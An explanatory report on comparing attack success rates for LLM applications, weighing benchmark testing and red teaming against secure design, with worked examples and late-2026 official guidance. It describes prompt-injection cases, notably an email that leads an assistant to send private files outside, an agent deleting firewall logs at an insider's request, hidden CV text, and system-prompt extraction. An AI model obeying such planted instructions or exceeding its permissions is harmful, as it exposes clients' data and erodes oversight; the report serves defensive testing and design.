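Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together justify comparing ASRs. The first is conceptual coherence: the quantities the testers want to estimate must themselves be comparable. Comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity: each published rate must accurately estimate the quantity it is supposed to represent. To check either condition, testers need to specify what counts as success,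 which attack goals matter, and what the attacker knows and can do.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack's rate was based on choosing from 392 responses to each request, while the established attack's rate was based on a single response. With 392 independent tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The study therefore didn't establish that the new attack was better.

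Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request at an unusually random setting and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap isn't reliable, but repetition alone may explain much of that jailbreak's apparent success. A fair test of a new attack would compare it with plain repetition given the same number of tries.

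The requests used in a test can make its attack success rate invalid. The 160 requests included harmless questions about using dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two plainly acceptable. An application that answers acceptable questions will look insecure on such a test. A company should read a benchmark's prompts before it worries about a bad score.

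A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Suppose half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so it reports an ASR of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The first system appears much safer, though the two are equally secure. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack.

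A fair comparison also needs enough prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each version of an application. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance would be 23%. By the same method, detecting a fall from 12% to 6% requires only about 280 prompts per version. Running identical prompts on both versions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts then matter less. A small custom benchmark can therefore show whether a large weakness has improved, but not which of two already secure versions is better.

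Combining benchmark and red-team results into one rate is harder to justify. If 24 of 200 benchmark prompts succeed and a red teamer succeeds in 3 of 300 attempts, the combined rate is 27 out of 500, or 5.4%. The bank could lower it to 2.7% by sending another 500 prompts that nobody expects to work. The red teamer's 1% also includes early attempts to learn how the assistant responds, so the finished attack may work more than 1% of the time, possibly every time.

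Once the red teamer has finished an attack, testers can turn it into a fixed test. To compare it fairly with benchmark attacks, they need to run both on the same new tasks, with the same judge and number of tries. CAISI's increase in attack success rate from 11% to 81% came from this kind of comparison.

| Figures | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|
| The same prompts on two versions of an application | Yes, with the same judge and number of tries, and enough prompts |
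| The same prompts on an application and its underlying model | Yes, if the judge is about equally accurate on both |
| Benchmark scores published by two suppliers | Only if they used the same version, judge, success rule and number of tries |
| Red-team results for two applications | Only with the same goals, access and budget, and testers of similar skill |
| Benchmark attacks and finished red-team attacks on the same new tasks | Yes, as a comparison of the attacks |
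| A benchmark's ASR and a red teamer's successes per attempt | No |

Red teaming can be valuable without producing a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that aim only to show that a failure is possible. If a red teamer extracts the planted client record on the 212th attempt, the bank should report the record, the route, the access and the effort it took. An ASR of 1 in 212 would omit most of what the bank needs to fix the weakness.

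## When are the results good enough to deploy?

A bank that has fixed the weaknesses its testers found still has to decide when its assistant is ready for clients. IMDA recommends setting a pass mark before testing, then comparing the results with that mark and examining the failures. David C and others who favour secure design don't think any pass mark can give enough assurance. They want developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the harm they can do.

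### Designing for attacks that succeed

The secure-design argument rests on the fact that LLMs have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, label parts of the prompt as data, or add an injection detector. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until it works, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks.

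David C compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair this flaw in ordinary software, but David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable". A developer should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. For example, if a bank's assistant reads emails from strangers and can look up any client, the bank should ask whether it would let those strangers do the lookups themselves.

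Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, gave similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and four agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and checking them at every action, not just when the agent starts. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Without access to the logs, it couldn't have deleted them, however the request was worded.

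Human approval is a weaker limit, because it depends on the person paying attention. ASD's ACSC and its partners want the designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, based on each action's likely impact and whether it can be reversed. The choice greatly affects the workload. If a clerk spends 30 seconds checking each of the 400 emails an assistant sends a day, the checks take more than three hours. If only the ten emails with attachments for new outside addresses need approval, the checks take five minutes, and the clerk is more likely to read them properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a concern that agents may act faster than people can review their actions. Microsoft's red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, so testers should attack this step too.

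Developers can also keep untrusted content away from powerful tools. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to client records than the stranger has. The rule comes from a discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista.

David C also points to a more elaborate 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails or web pages. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks tool calls that break a rule. A malicious email can still corrupt the information the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

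These limits make applications less useful, though there is little evidence of how much. Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. The models behind *SecureGARD*'s control layer also left much of their legitimate work unfinished. Some requests are hard to combine with strict separation. If a user says "do whatever Maria's email asks", the assistant has to take instructions from the email. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs struggling with this trade-off between security and usefulness.

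ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, a bank probably shouldn't let an agent handle client records, however well the agent does in tests. Many companies will find this advice too restrictive, particularly where an agent would replace a process that already goes wrong fairly often.

Limiting a model's actions also does little when the harm lies in its answer. For example, a dishonest candidate can hide text in a CV to get a high score from a model that has no tools. The recruiter can have someone check the scores, test how often hidden text changes them, or decide not to use an LLM to score CVs.

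### Setting a pass mark and reviewing the failures

IMDA says there can be no universal pass mark, so each organisation has to choose its own. It should do so before testing, because people who have seen a score of 93% may convince themselves that a pass mark of 92% is high enough.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could fail 80 prompts and still pass. Agencies can change the pass mark. IMDA justifies the default on the grounds that most users are harmless and unlikely to try sophisticated attacks, and that no application can resist every creative attack.

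Such a pass mark is reasonable for casual misuse, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a targeted attacker, who will look for the few attacks that work and reuse them. IMDA partly deals with this through "hard gates", which are limits an application must meet whatever its overall score. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA wants no failures on the benchmark. A bank could add its own hard gate, such as no disclosure of one client's records to another. Meeting it would show that the developers had dealt with the known cases, but IMDA accepts that unusual prompts might still cause a failure.

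Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the application with its underlying model, its previous version, similar products or a person doing the same job. Comparisons with people need care when testing attacks, because the same failure rate can carry different risks. If a fraudulent email fools 3% of clerks and 3% of the assistant's test runs, the clerks still have different habits and can warn each other, while an email that reliably fools the assistant may work against every copy of it until somebody notices.

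Reviewing the failures matters more than choosing the pass mark. IMDA warns that an application that scores 99% could still have critical or highly dangerous failures in the remaining 1%, so someone has to read the failures and judge how severe they are. If some are unacceptable, the organisation should tighten the pass mark, even if the application met the original one. It may relax the mark if the failures are minor or another safeguard contains them, but it has to document the evidence rather than quietly lower the mark to get a pass.

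This last rule lets an organisation take account of secure design. If the assistant can't send anything without approval, the bank can justify accepting more failures when it tests the assistant's drafts.

### An email assistant with a good score

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that reads employees' incoming email, searches their files and sends replies. The company runs 400 benchmark prompts, and two attacks succeed, an ASR of 0.5%. Both make the assistant write a reply in a silly style. Red teamers then find three more weaknesses. An employee can get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, and an outsider's email can put a misleading sentence in the daily summary. The third is much worse. An email that looks like a supplier's query makes the assistant find private files and send them to an outside address. The testers repeat this attack 40 times, and it works 10 times.

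| View | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark alone, with a 95% or 99% pass mark | Release | 99.5% of the attacks failed |
| Adaptive red teaming | Hold | Testers have a repeatable way to steal files |
| Combined testing with IMDA's thresholds | Hold until the attack and its variants fail | Sending out private files breaks a hard gate |
| Secure design | Hold until the assistant can't send private files out by itself | Another email may work even after the developers block this one |

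Few supporters of benchmarks would really ignore the stolen files, but a company that had run only the benchmark wouldn't know about them.

The ASR of 0.5% is not an estimate of how often the file attack works. Anyone who finds this attack can use it again, and at 25% per attempt, sending it to ten employees would succeed at least once about 94% of the time if the attempts were independent. The damage is also far greater. The company can estimate the loss from each type of attack as

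$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{cost per success}.$$

Suppose 2,000 ordinary attacks a year succeed 0.5% of the time, and each success costs $100 in staff time. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. If four attackers a year try to steal files, with a 25% success rate and a cost of $200,000 per theft, the expected loss from theft is $200,000 a year. Nobody knows how common such attacks are, so four a year may be far too high. But even one attempt every ten years would bring the expected loss from theft to $5,000 a year, five times as much as from all the ordinary attacks.

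The two sides disagree more about the repair. If the developers improve the filter and the attack then fails in all 200 reworded versions, its true success rate could still be around 1.5%, even for emails of the same kind. The table's assumptions are that success rate, four attempts a year and a clerk who misses one malicious email in twenty.

| Repair | Success rate per attempt | Expected yearly loss |
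|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $200,000 |
| Better filter | 1.5% | $12,000 |
| A clerk approves every file sent outside | 1.25% | $10,000 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 0.075% | $600 |
| No access to files while handling outside email | Zero, unless the restriction has a flaw | Close to zero |

A company following IMDA might accept the filter and clerk together, with a written explanation. The last repair fits David C's approach better, because an attacker who learns to evade the filter could push the attack's success rate back towards 25%. With that repair, employees would have to attach files themselves when they reply to outsiders. That seems acceptable here, although a company that bought the assistant mainly to send documents to customers might prefer the clerk.

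### Finding out why an attack worked

Developers need to know which part of the application failed before they can choose a sensible repair. IMDA suggests breaking the results down by attack technique, type of sensitive data and whether the user appeared harmless or hostile. Testers should also break them down by language. If an assistant fails 4 of 400 prompts, and all four are among the 20 written in Malay, the overall failure rate is 1% but the rate in Malay is 20%. Twenty prompts is a small sample, so the testers should write more in Malay before deciding how serious the problem is.

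Teams should also read the individual failures. Two attacks may produce the same leak for different reasons, one because the filter missed an encoded request and the other because the assistant retrieved a document the user had no right to see. A very bad score may also come from a faulty judge.

The company tests the input filter without the model by sending it known attacks and harmless messages. Many filters give each message a score and block it if the score is above a cut-off. IMDA distinguishes a filter that fails to recognise an attack from one that recognises it but scores it just below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off helps only in the second case, and it usually blocks more harmless messages too.

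| Cut-off | Attacks missed, out of 200 | Harmless emails blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 110 |

If the company receives 5,000 harmless emails a day, the lower cut-off would raise the number it wrongly blocks from 200 to 550. The company might do better to keep the old cut-off and add a separate check for the kind of attack the filter misses.

The developers can then change one component at a time and repeat the attack. If the file attack works equally often with the filter on and off, the malicious text may never reach the filter, perhaps because the filter checks the body of an email but not the attachment. If the attack works when the testers paste its text into the prompt but not when they send it by email, the email system may be removing or shortening it. IMDA also recommends testing the model and system prompt together, without retrieval or earlier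 conversation, to see whether the failure persists.

Changing several components at once saves time but makes it hard to tell which change worked. A stricter system prompt might stop the attack while a new filter does nothing, and the company would keep paying for the filter. After any change to the system prompt, IMDA wants testers to rerun the full test set, since fixing one type of failure can cause another.

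### Retesting after release

A test result applies only to the version tested. *AI Insights*, British government advice updated in March 2026, says that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or supplier to another. A prompt that made the old model refuse may confuse the new one, and the new model may be able to decode text that the old one couldn't.

IMDA recommends different amounts of retesting for different situations. A scheduled review may need only a small selection of the original prompts. If user complaints reveal subjects that the original set left out, testers need to add prompts that cover them. After a significant change, such as a new model, system prompt, feature or connection to another system, they should repeat the same benchmarks to see its effect.

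When the application can do something new, it needs new tests as well as the old ones. If the bank gives its assistant a payment tool, none of the existing prompts will test whether an attacker can make it send money, so the testers have to add that attack goal and red teamers need time with the tool. A new data source also requires new tests for indirect injection. IMDA warns that documents and system prompts from unverified public collections may contain malicious instructions, so the bank should check them before adding them.

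Attackers' methods also change while the application stays the same. CAISI therefore thinks security evaluations have to keep evolving. David C suggests logging tool calls and watching for failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. The bank could treat a series of rejected record lookups as an early warning, and its testers could draw on them in the next round of testing.

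ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend introducing agents gradually and giving them more access and independence as evaluations support it. The email assistant might begin by drafting replies for employees to send, then send routine replies within the company, and only later write to outsiders. The organisation should also be able to revoke permissions or restore an earlier version when something goes wrong. Gradual deployment takes longer than releasing the assistant with full access at once, but a mistaken decision does less harm.

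### Legal requirements and official guidance in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making a pass mark compulsory. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Providers must also make these systems resistant to manipulation and allow human oversight, so the Act contains elements of both views. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but software that ranks job applicants generally is.

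Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament approved a set of simplifications in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The deadline for most high-risk systems on the EU AI Act's main list is now 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research. Mills adds that a company takes on a provider's duties if it sells someone else's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A recruiter who adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs could therefore be responsible for testing it.

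In the United States, guidance from CAISI and its parent agency NIST is largely voluntary or still in draft. CAISI advised in January 2025 that evaluations of agent hijacking need to be adaptive. A year later, it was still gathering evidence on safeguards. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI mentions minimum permissions and approval for consequential actions, and asks how mature such controls are and how widely developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions. These questions suggest CAISI didn't yet consider the methods settled.

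In October 2026 the centre, apparently under the new name CAISSI, helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. They include preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes an action that nobody, including an attacker, directed it to take. The file theft in the email example would therefore fall outside the definition, although the same practices would be useful.

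NIST (2026) published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks on agents and the available mitigations, and NIST intends it to inform later standards. For now, a company may find it most useful as a common vocabulary for its contracts with testers.

IMDA's starter kit and the joint advice from ASD's ACSC are also recommendations, not laws. A bank may face stricter rules from its regulator. Singapore's central bank, for instance, consulted in 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risks at financial institutions. For most applications, though, the organisation has to decide how many successful attacks it can accept and be ready to justify that decision.

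### Where the two views agree

IMDA and the supporters of secure design start from different positions but agree on several points. IMDA considers adversarial testing necessary but insufficient, and wants organisations to combine it with secure design and threat modelling. ASD's ACSC and its partners, including the NCSC, recommend red teaming before and after release. Neither side expects an application to resist every attack, but both would not deploy the email assistant while a stranger could use it to steal files.

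Only testing will reveal whether the limits on an application hold. A permission rule may contain a mistake, a clerk may approve a malicious email, and a supposedly separate model may turn out to have access to a tool. Effective limits also make a pass mark easier to justify, because the worst remaining failure may then be an embarrassing reply rather than the loss of private files.

The remaining disagreement is about severe harm that an application could cause through an attack nobody has found. IMDA allows an organisation to release the application if it has met its hard gates, examined the failures and documented its reasons. David C would first want a restriction that works even when the model is deceived. For harm that is severe and hard to reverse, David C's position is more persuasive, since a few hundred failed attacks can't show that the next one will fail. For minor or reversible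 harm, the loss of usefulness from such a restriction may outweigh the damage it prevents, and a pass mark with a careful review of failures is probably enough.
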